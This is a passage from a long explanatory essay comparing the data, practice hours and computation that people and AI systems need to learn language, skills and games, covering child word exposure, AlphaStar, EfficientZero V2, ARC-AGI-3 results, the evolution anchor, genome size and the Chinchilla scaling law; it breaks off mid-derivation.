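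Coral's home was unusually talkative, with roughly 10 million words a year, about twice the Denver average. When trained on half of that speech, which is close to what an average Denver child hears, the agent acquired only 19% of the vocabulary it reached on all the data. Ordinary children learn to talk from that amount, so the agent probably needs more speech than a child does, even though it is trained on each day's speech dozens of times. Adjusting the agent's settings to the smaller amount might narrow the difference. BabyLM's organizers limited repeats in 2025 partly because they considered dozens of exposures to the same text implausible for a child. Raviv and colleagues defend their repeats as a stand-in for sleep, but nobody has shown that a baby's brain replays a day's speech 25 times.

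### Why are children still ahead?

In his 2023 article, Frank offered three possible explanations for the difference: children may start with some knowledge of the world, their language comes with sights and other sensations, and they learn it by interacting with people.

The first has had the least direct testing. Vong's model and the Princeton agents acquired some nouns and speech sounds with no language built in, which weakens the case for innate knowledge of those particular things. Neither study covered grammar, where the argument for innate knowledge is strongest. BabyLM's models did learn a lot of grammar, but from written text with the words already separated. The design of the learner clearly matters, though. Most of the progress in BabyLM has come from researchers improving the networks and training tasks, and people also chose the Princeton agent's schedule of replay and staged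 learning.

The evidence on richer input is mixed. Pictures let Vong's model connect words to things, which text alone can't do, but they didn't make models better overall in BabyLM. The difference may lie in the pictures, since Vong's came from a head camera, which shows what a child is looking at while someone talks about it. Blind children learn language without sight, so there is reason not to expect too much from it.

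Developmental psychologists are the strongest advocates of social learning. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics argues that children learn actively, in ways that change as their social, cognitive and motor skills grow. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* describes her view that children keep creating new chances to learn by exploring. A crawling baby reaches different objects from a sitting one, and a toddler who points at a dog hears the word "dog" when most interested in it. The institute's *Brains over Bots* quotes her suggestion that AI designers may need to start again from the ground up. Her paper proposes a theoretical framework and doesn't measure how much data this kind of learning saves.

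No experiment described here has tested it properly either. The closest anyone has come is BabyLM's interactive track, which lets a model receive corrections to its writing, and this gave lower scores than plain reading. But the small model can't ask what a word means, look where the teacher is looking, or want anything that words could get it. Vong's model and the Princeton agents are also passive. They learn from a recording of what the child chose to look at and what adults said in response to that child, so they benefit from some of the child's choices without making any. The Princeton group plans to add gestures and facial expressions, according to Кузнецова–Фантони, and Raviv and colleagues suggest eventually building an agent that can act in its surroundings and learn from the results.

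## How much practice do people and machines need to learn a skill?

Practice means acting and then learning from the results, and hours of practice are easier to count than words heard or bits seen. People need few hours of practice for many everyday skills and thousands for expertise, while some of the best-known AI systems needed centuries of practice.

### Hours of human practice

Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the child is then awake for 14.5 hours a day, the total reaches about 90,000 hours by age 18. An American who attends kindergarten through 12th grade for 180 days a year and 6.5 hours a day spends about 15,000 of those hours in school.

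Learning to drive takes a tiny fraction of that time. Dwarkesh Patel puts it at about 20 hours in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. California requires teenagers to do 50 hours of supervised practice before the driving test. That much practice gives only basic competence, since new teenage drivers crash far more often per mile than experienced adults.

The best-known evidence on expertise comes from Anders Ericsson and colleagues, who asked violin students in Berlin in the early 1990s how much they had practiced. By age 18, the best students had practiced alone for an average of about 7,400 hours, the good ones for 5,300, and those training to be music teachers for 3,400. Individuals vary too much to support the "10,000-hour rule" that writers later drew from this study. In Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli's 2007 survey of Argentine chess players, the masters had needed about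 11,000 hours on average, but one had needed only 3,000 and another more than 23,000. These figures also rely on people's memories of their own practice. Ten thousand hours is still a reasonable order of magnitude for an expert.

### Driving and StarCraft

According to a LessWrong essay on why AI systems seem to need so much more practice than people, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software. A teenager who practices for 50 hours at 30 miles an hour drives 1,500 miles. Waymo's total is about 130,000 times that, and Tesla's is about 6.7 million times.

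These ratios don't account for what a teenager already knows about moving objects, other people and roads. Patel counts all 16 years of a teenager's life as practice and still finds that Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. That range fits Tesla better than Waymo. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles took 330 million hours, about 4,200 times as long. Waymo's 200 million miles took 6.7 million hours, only about 80 times as long, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

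However, mileage is a loose measure of training data. The cars drove much of that distance with software that could already drive, and nothing shows how few miles would have been enough. The companies are also aiming for a much lower crash rate than a new driver's.

Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's training data is unfair, but argues that no existing algorithm could match a teenager even on equal terms. Nobody can take a general learning program, let it spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then give it 30 hours in a real car and get a competent driver. If such a program existed, he says, someone would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. That last step is weaker than the rest, since such a program might cost too much to train or be too big for a car's computer.

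StarCraft II gives a cleaner comparison because researchers can count the games that both humans and machines play. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's factions and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

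AlphaStar first learned to imitate people. Its training data included 971,000 human games, and at about 10 minutes each they add up to 18.5 years of play. An early version that had done nothing except imitate beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at roughly the level of a mid-ranked human, in 95% of games, according to DeepMind (2019). AlphaStar then played against copies and variants of itself. The paper gives no total for this stage, but the LessWrong essay derives one from the training setup. Twelve programs trained in parallel for 44 days, each on about 25,000 new game steps a second, and a step covered an average of 0.369 seconds of game time:

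12 × 25,000 × 0.369 s × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2e11 seconds, or about 13,300 years

The estimate assumes that half of the 50,000 steps each program processed per second were repeats, because AlphaStar trained on its data twice. It covers all 12 programs, so each one had about 1,100 years of play. Since 10,000 hours is just over one year, each program had about 1,000 times as much practice as a person who had played for 10,000 hours, and the whole group had about 12,000 times as much.

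### Hiding what people already know

AlphaStar started with random parameters, while a person who opens StarCraft for the first time already knows what a soldier, a wall and a map are. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to measure how much this kind of knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, collects a key and reaches a door. They gave players no instructions. They then redrew the game to hide particular cues, without changing its rules or the shortest route, and had 120 new people play each version.

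| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen rotated, or arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain colored blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 |
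| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden | 20 |

Players did worse without the basic sense that distinct objects are worth investigating than without the knowledge that ladders are for climbing or that keys open doors. With every visual cue hidden, they died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original game, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the people who quit were the ones struggling most, the true average time for that version may be higher than 20 minutes.

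Most of the same changes barely affected a machine. On a smaller version of the game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, while a reinforcement learning program that was rewarded for finding surprising situations needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Replacing the pictures with meaningless textures raised the human figure to 6,500 but did not change the program's. The program slowed down only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, which roughly doubled the practice it needed. Dubey and colleagues suspect that this is because its network was designed to treat similar-looking patches of an image in the same way, which is a form of built-in knowledge.

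Prior knowledge clearly explains part of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain without it. If hiding all the cues in the small game had raised the human figure elevenfold, as it did for time in the large one, people would have needed about 33,000 key presses, still 120 times fewer than the program. But players in the hardest version could still see, and they knew that unsupported things fall and what the arrow keys did. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with gravity reversed and the keys scrambled, and struggled badly with it themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

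A 2021 study also supports the importance of prior knowledge. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program by hand, and it learned simple Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people. Byrnes objects that the program wasn't a neural network, so its success doesn't show that neural networks would learn as quickly with the same knowledge.

### Practice in the imagination

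A program can also get more out of each hour of play by learning how the game works and then practicing in its own simulation. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play.

Their program has four networks. One turns the screen into a compact description of the situation. Another uses that description and a possible action to predict the next situation and the points gained. A policy network suggests promising actions, and a value network estimates how many points will follow from a situation. Before each move, the program samples up to eight actions, uses the prediction network to simulate 16 steps that could follow from them, and picks the action with the best predicted result. Training then adjusts the policy network toward the choices made by this search.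 The program also repeats the search on earlier situations with its improved networks, which lets it learn more from the same experience.

Scores on the benchmark run from 0 for random play to 1 for a human player:

normalized score = (program − random) ÷ (human − random)

EfficientZero V2's median score over the 26 games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. A few large wins raise the mean, such as 61,810 points against the human player's 8,503 in Asterix. It scored below the human on 11 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, where players search a city for clues and stolen goods, it got 100 points against the human's 69,571, and in Freeway it scored zero. According to the LessWrong essay, the games it loses tend to have rare rewards or large mazes to explore, while the ones it wins are mostly fast games that reward each good move immediately. People do well in games with rare rewards or large mazes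 because they can guess, for example, that a detective game involves looking for clues.

Getting a diamond in Minecraft is a harder test, because a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 in 2025 on 2,500 hours of video of people playing. It learned to predict what the screen would show after each key press, then practiced only inside those predictions. According to the essay, it was the first program to get diamonds without playing the game during training, and it did much better than earlier systems trained on 100 times as much data. It learned most of what it needed even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours recorded which keys the players had pressed. Still, a person watching 40 hours of video a week would need more than a year to watch all 2,500 hours.

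Byrnes doesn't accept that such programs learn as efficiently as people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which played about 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the rest "in its head", he would find this interesting but still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learned. People also replay events in their minds, he says, but they pay little attention to what's in front of them while they do, so imagined practice replaces real experience instead of adding to it.

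In the settings that Wang and colleagues list, EfficientZero V2 trains once for each real move, on 256 stored situations, and searches each of them again with 16 imagined steps. That makes 256 × 16 ≈ 4,100 imagined steps for every real one, so two hours of real play come with about 10 months of imagined play. By that count, the program has practiced thousands of times longer than a person who has played for two hours.

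Whether to count imagined practice depends on the question. A robotics company that has only a few hours with a real robot should count real practice, because imagined practice uses only computation. Byrnes is right to include the imagined games when judging whether a program learns the way a person does, unless the brain also runs vast numbers of fast simulations outside awareness. One commenter suggested that it might, but Byrnes found this implausible.

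Imagined practice also can't explain the mileage of self-driving cars, since Waymo and Tesla both already train in simulations generated by learned models. The LessWrong essay attributes the mileage mainly to the small size of the networks that fit in a car. It estimates a 60% chance that a far larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

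### Learning from the prompt

These programs began training with no knowledge beyond what their design built in. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal before it meets a new task in its prompt. If a programmer pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar code library, the model can usually write working code with it after one reading. A human programmer can do much the same, having already learned to program. Both have learned what a function is and how manuals are written, so they only need the manual for what is new. A network with random parameters would have to learn English and programming from the manual alone.

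A child who sees a zebra and hears its name similarly already knows about animals, horses and stripes, and only the word is new. In the model, the prompt changes only the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, which steer the output. An adult being taught a skill is therefore more like a model learning in context than one training from scratch. But the adult keeps the skill, while the model loses it when the session ends unless someone saves notes or retrains it. The model's earlier learning also took far more text than any person's, and the BabyLM models, trained on about as many words as a child hears, could hardly learn from a prompt at all.

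### How ARC-AGI-3 counts practice

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, has directly compared in-context learning in AI with learning in people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its benchmark of 135 small puzzle games that players have never seen before. Each turn shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, and the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers, much as Dubey and colleagues did in their masked versions.

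The benchmark measures how many actions a player takes to finish each level on first contact with a game:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model's score for a level is the square of the number of actions a typical successful person needs divided by the number the model needs. If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1%. Squaring the ratio lowers the score for trial and error, and a cap prevents one lucky shortcut from raising the average much. Later levels count for more because they require everything the player has learned in the earlier ones. Thinking doesn't count as an action for people or models.

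The human figures come from ARC Prize's tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes every game as solvable by humans, meaning only that at least two people finished it. Across the 25 public games, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 people finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed that level, so it reflects fairly successful players. Before April 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best player's result, which sometimes depended on luck.

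When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from AI even after models could finish the games. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, while the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

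Part of the rise came from a change in how the tests handled the model's memory. The foundation's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 did much better when it kept its private reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. The foundation later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 had scored in the standard setup. In that setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an eightfold gain in about two months.

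The better setup is arguably also fairer, because the human players could remember their earlier moves. But how much a model learns in context then depends on how much of the session it can keep, and people have no such setting.

Astra learned the games by building a model of each one, somewhat like EfficientZero V2 but in symbols. Its notes recorded where the objects were, what each control did and the planned sequence of moves, in a compact code it made up. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gets older models to do this deliberately. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. With this software, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games without any change to their parameters.

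Byrnes's point about imagined games applies here too, since a model can try out any number of moves in its reasoning before it makes one. The benchmark did not count that reasoning, or the thinking people did before they moved. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted.

The games may not have been entirely new to the models. The foundation believes that developers' models had absorbed a great deal of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks, so it built the private games to differ from the public ones. Practice on similar puzzles between March and September could still have helped the models. Even so, the best models now need less trial and error than people to learn short games with fixed rules, so it is not generally true that AI systems need far more to learn something new.

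### What remains after pretraining

Patel thinks the gap remains for most jobs, which take longer to learn than a puzzle game. He argues that if pretraining were simply a model's version of growing up, a pretrained model should learn a new skill about as easily as an educated adult. But an adult doesn't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language, while AI developers pay at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have. The experts write sample answers, explain their reasoning and write the criteria for scoring a model's attempts. His examples include skills as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files.

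The models also practice each task far more times than people do. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with a common form of reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Over 500 exercises, a student making two attempts at each would make 1,000 in total, and a model making 1,000 at each would make 500,000.

Patel's evidence here comes from job advertisements and common training practice, which show what developers do, not the minimum they need to do. Developers want a model that handles nearly every case a customer might bring, and hiring more experts is a straightforward way to cover unusual ones. They have also had little reason to limit the number of examples, because one round of training serves every later user. A model that can already do part of a job from a written brief may need much less extra training than the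 number of hired experts suggests.

His argument from robotics is harder to answer. He says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended physical work. But pretraining on text gives a model little of the experience with weight, grip and balance that a person brings to the controls, so the two still don't start with the same prior knowledge.

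For skills learned from text and code, a fair test would give a pretrained model and an educated adult the same course in a subject new to both, and count the exercises each needs to reach the same standard. ARC-AGI-3 does this for games that take a person about 20 minutes at most. A subject that takes a person months to learn is a different test, because the model must either keep months of work in its prompt or store what it learns in its parameters. By Patel's figures, storing it in the parameters still takes many experts and many attempts.

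## Should evolution count as part of a person's training?

Counts of a person's FLOP, words and practice hours start at birth, when much of the brain is already in place. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt from the start. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) cites the example of closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Pups raised by a mother of another species still grow up to dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one.

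Zador, a neuroscientist, attributes an animal's abilities to two nested loops. Evolution changes the genome over generations, and learning changes the brain within one life. A model that starts from random parameters has to gain through training what an animal gets from both loops, so he thinks "supervised evolution" would describe that training about as well as "learning" does. On this view, comparing a model's trillions of tokens with the roughly 200 million words a person takes in by adulthood leaves out most of the person's training. Zador also notes that people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, so examples such as colts and mice may lead us to overestimate a human baby's head start.

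### The evolution anchor

Cotra estimated evolution's contribution as well as the lifetime anchor. Her evolution anchor assumes that training a transformative model takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years (roughly 1e16 seconds) ago.

Most animals have tiny nervous systems, so she took the nematode, a small worm, as typical. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she allowed 1e4 FLOP/s per worm:

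1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 s = 1e41 FLOP

This is 1e17 times her estimate for a human lifetime. Grok 4's entire training run, at 5e26 FLOP, equals 50 seconds of evolution.

Our own ancestors' brains performed hardly any of the 1e41 FLOP. A single line of descent, with one brain at a time running at the modern human rate of 1e15 FLOP/s, would have performed at most 1e31. The rest comes from counting whole populations, because selection requires animals that fail as well as animals that succeed. But worm numbers depend on the food supply, and Cotra thinks populations were far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy measure of how good a brain is, since a clever animal can die in a flood.

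She offered AlphaStar as evidence that engineers can train systems more efficiently than evolution did. Its training took 1e23 FLOP, equivalent to less than a second of evolutionary history, so if training were no more efficient than natural selection, the program should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She gave the anchor a weight of 10% in her forecast and estimated about a 10% chance that a transformative model would need even more computation.

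### From 2e40 to 1e60

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the main attempts to correct Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP. Nuño Sempere had objected that Cotra counted the compute for the animals' brains but not for simulating their environment. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that, over a billion years, running the game Minecraft would add 5e27 FLOP and an atmospheric simulation about 4e29, both negligible next to 1e41. Even if the environment took as much compute as all the neurons, the total would only double, and that would allow 2e10 FLOP/s for every square meter of the Earth's surface.

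A blogger called Meandering Moose estimated evolution's compute by counting atoms. He assumed 1 FLOP per second for each of the 1e28 atoms in each of 1e10 people, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, and got 1e60 FLOP over 1e16 seconds. The factor of a million is arbitrary, and simulating an atom takes much more than 1 FLOP per second.

Ege Erdil's estimate starts from the energy the Earth receives and radiates, about 4e24 joules a year. At the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, that is enough for 1e47 erasures a year at the temperature of deep space. Erdil then cut the figure by about 11 orders of magnitude, because a FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real systems run far above the limit, most of the energy never reached living things, and the Earth is about 100 times warmer than space. That leaves 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion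 years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6e40 FLOP, and of the whole human body, which gave 2e40 FLOP. They consider 2e40 an upper bound, but calling it that is generous. If brains running at 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts had used all of the Earth's energy for a billion years, they would have performed 2e47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's figures therefore hold only if at most a few millionths of that energy powered computation.

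Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. Even if it almost never does so, anyone who asks how long it takes lives on a planet where it happened. In the discussion around *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil put the correction for this at up to six orders of magnitude, but he also gave a reason to make no correction. In Robin Hanson's model of how life advances through rare steps, the last such step would have come around 300 million years ago. Erdil thinks the abilities that matter appeared within the last 10 million years, so they would not have depended on a rare step.

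| What is counted | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Earth's energy, at the human body's efficiency | 2e40 |
| Earth's energy, at the human brain's efficiency | 6e40 |
| Neurons of all animals | 1e41 |
| Neurons, with a correction for luck | up to 1e47 |
| Earth's energy, from the Landauer limit | 1e45 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 1e60 |

The estimates vary so widely mainly because they answer different questions. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution performed from the computation people would need to simulate it, and they say the critics don't. Simulating a process can take far more computation than the process performs, as Carlsmith argued about hurricanes. The computation needed to simulate atoms is therefore irrelevant to how much training a person has received, which leaves a range of roughly 2e40 to 1e47.

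### What fits in a genome

The most common reply is that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador compares this with a list of the brain's connections. Picking out one neuron among 1e11 takes log2(1e11), or about 37 bits, and the brain has at least 1e14 connections:

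37 bits × 1e14 connections = 3.7e15 bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is. By contrast, a full list for the nematode, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, takes only about 7 kilobytes, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that the genome is too small for evolution to count as the human version of pretraining. Patel estimates that frontier models take up terabytes, thousands of times the size of the genome. His figure of 3 gigabytes for the genome is four times too large because it counts each base pair as a byte. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, though some of the rest controls when genes switch on. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with brains, since every cell needs genes for getting energy and disposing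 of waste.

The genome is too small for babies to inherit trained connections in bulk. But its size limits only how much evolution could pass on, not how much computation it took to find it. An eight-digit safe combination, for example, can take 100 million tries to guess. Evolution could likewise have used the 1e41 FLOP to find something very short.

AI development has a counterpart to evolution. The code that defines a network and its training is much smaller than the finished parameters, and companies find it through experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If evolution counts as part of a person's training, the comparable total for a model includes decades of research by the whole field as well as the final training run. Researchers also borrowed from evolution directly. Zador points out that the structure of the visual system inspired convolutional networks,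 which for years were the standard design for recognizing images.

Cotra also considered a genome anchor, a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes (750 million), and estimated a median of 3e33 FLOP to train it. She doubted that researchers could build one soon, because each parameter would need to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. A mouse's genome is as large as a person's, so by the same logic a mouse-sized model that could learn a new game in minutes would have cost about $2 million to train, and nobody had one in 2020. Models have since learned to do this, and scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September, but Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters, thousands of times as many as the genome anchor has.

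### Wiring, learning rules and rewards

Zador proposes that the genome contains a set of wiring rules. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors" is one such rule, and it can wire a grid of any size. Real brains also have repeated structure. For example, the part of the cortex that handles sound looks much like the part that handles sight. Rats show how such rules and learning can work together. When pups first leave the nest, their brains immediately start to form a map, with particular cells active in particular places. Rats have an innate tendency to make these maps but learn what each one contains. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues have since recast the question in terms of artificial networks so that they could study it quantitatively, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024).

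The genome may also specify how the brain learns. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, discussed this with Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025). He raised the possibility that each area of the cortex learns to predict any part of its input from any other part, while a language model learns to predict only the next token. He stressed that nobody knows which learning rule the cortex uses.

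Marblestone's own hunch is that the brain's advantage lies in its reward functions, the signals that guide what it learns. Language models pretrain on one simple goal, but the genome may set many goals for different brain areas and activate them at different ages. He draws on a theory by Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who compared teenagers with self-driving cars. In this theory, old regions beneath the cortex contain fixed circuits with their own crude sensory processing. One such circuit might make a child flinch when something small and dark skitters closer. Another region learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex was representing a moment before. Once the cortex has a concept of spiders, hearing "there's a spider on your back" is enough to trigger the prediction. Patel compared each such rule to a line of code, and a thousand lines would take up almost none of the genome.

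There is some evidence that evolution built fixed circuits beneath the cortex that help teach it. Researchers who mapped the cell types of the mouse brain found many more unusual types in the regions beneath the cortex than in the cortex. Fixed circuits probably need distinct cell types, because neurons can recognize the right partners by the proteins they carry. However, researchers don't know what most of these cells do or how they connect. Some of these regions also control hunger and body temperature, which could explain much of the variety without any role in teaching the cortex.

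If the theory is right, a child learns more from each word than a model does partly because innate rewards draw the child toward faces, voices and eye contact. The genome would then account for part of the social learning that developmental psychologists emphasize.

### Between evolution and a lifetime

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in his October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He first suggested that DNA somehow encodes the brain's weights, since a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes. When Patel brought up the size of the genome, Karpathy agreed that it doesn't contain the weights but said it does contain learning algorithms.

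Patel then objected that evolution gives us a way to find knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining gives a model both facts and the circuits that let it learn from a prompt. He thinks the facts may even hold models back, and would like to keep only the circuits. By his account, only some of pretraining corresponds to evolution, but nobody has measured how much.

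Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar argument to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that pretraining and reinforcement learning lie somewhere between evolution and human learning, because models start from random weights and brains don't. He placed in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He accepted that the gap in sample efficiency is a real puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter.

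Amodei's view is plausible but hard to test. A lifetime takes about 1e24 FLOP and evolution about 1e41, so a training run of almost any size would fall between them. Grok 4's run is about a sixth of the way from a lifetime to evolution on a log scale.

Patel asked why companies still train models to use individual programs such as Slack if pretraining already does for models what evolution did for people. Amodei answered that the goal is generalization. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other text, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as house prices that rise with floor area. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize better in the same way as its tasks become more varied.

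### The inheritance in the text

A model also benefits from work done before its training. Karpathy describes pretraining as imitation of what people have put on the internet, and those people did the observing, arguing and calculating that the text records. At about three-quarters of a word per token, Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. At 300 words an hour, the pace that Tomlinson and colleagues take as typical for an author, writing them took about 37 billion hours, or some 460,000 careers. If a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, the writing took about 1.3e29 FLOP, some 3,500 times as much as the training run. People write casual posts much faster, and web text contains copies, but even a tenth of this estimate would be about 350 times the training compute.

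People also inherit knowledge. Patel borrows an example from the researcher Joe Henrich about a bean that is poisonous unless the cook follows about ten steps exactly. People took generations of trial and error to discover the steps, but a child can learn them from a parent. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years each, their brains have performed about 1e35 FLOP, and both the child and the model benefit from the results. The model also benefits indirectly from evolution, because people with evolved eyes and fears wrote its training text. If evolution's 1e41 FLOP is added to both sides, the difference between Grok 4's training compute and that of a human lifetime becomes negligible.

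An employer comparing a model with a worker can leave out evolution and most inherited culture, because neither has to be paid for. The exception is the part of that culture that developers now buy, in the form of worked examples and explanations that experts write for them. Patel describes this as an industry earning billions of dollars a year.

A test of how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar subject should compare it with an educated adult, excluding the model's pretraining and the adult's evolution and earlier learning. Childhood is a better match for pretraining, though this comparison makes people look like more efficient learners than they are, because babies are born with rules that took evolution a very long time to find. The evolution anchor is useful mainly as a loose upper bound on the computation needed to produce intelligence from scratch, since engineers can set their own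 goals and don't have to wait for animals to reproduce.

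## Would larger models learn from less data?

The genome is too small to hold a trained brain, so it can't by itself explain how a child learns so much from about 200 million words. Another possible explanation is that a brain is much bigger than a language model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. Samuel Knoche's LessWrong essay on AI and practice, cited above, uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumored 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, these figures make the brain 15 to 20 times larger.

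In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes that brains are enormously oversized networks that learn in large steps from a small, varied and heavily filtered stream of experience. In his terms, brains minimize bias, the systematic error that more examples wouldn't remove, while language models minimize variance, the error that comes from which examples a learner saw. This is a conjecture, but it depends partly on how far size can substitute for data, which experiments have measured.

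### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text at DeepMind. They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a fixed minimum loss, which exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about 21%, and doubling the tokens shrinks the third by about 18%.

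Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from the colors of the dots in a chart and got α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. One of the original lead authors confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla actually used. A separate reconstruction in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) also found the original error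 bars far too narrow, but supported the main result that size and data should grow together.

### What unlimited size would save

Patel uses the law to argue that size can't explain the gap between models and people. His argument starts from a model whose developer has split a fixed amount of compute between size and data in the best way. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so at a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the size term by α% of its value, and the missing tokens raise the data term by β% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

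α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

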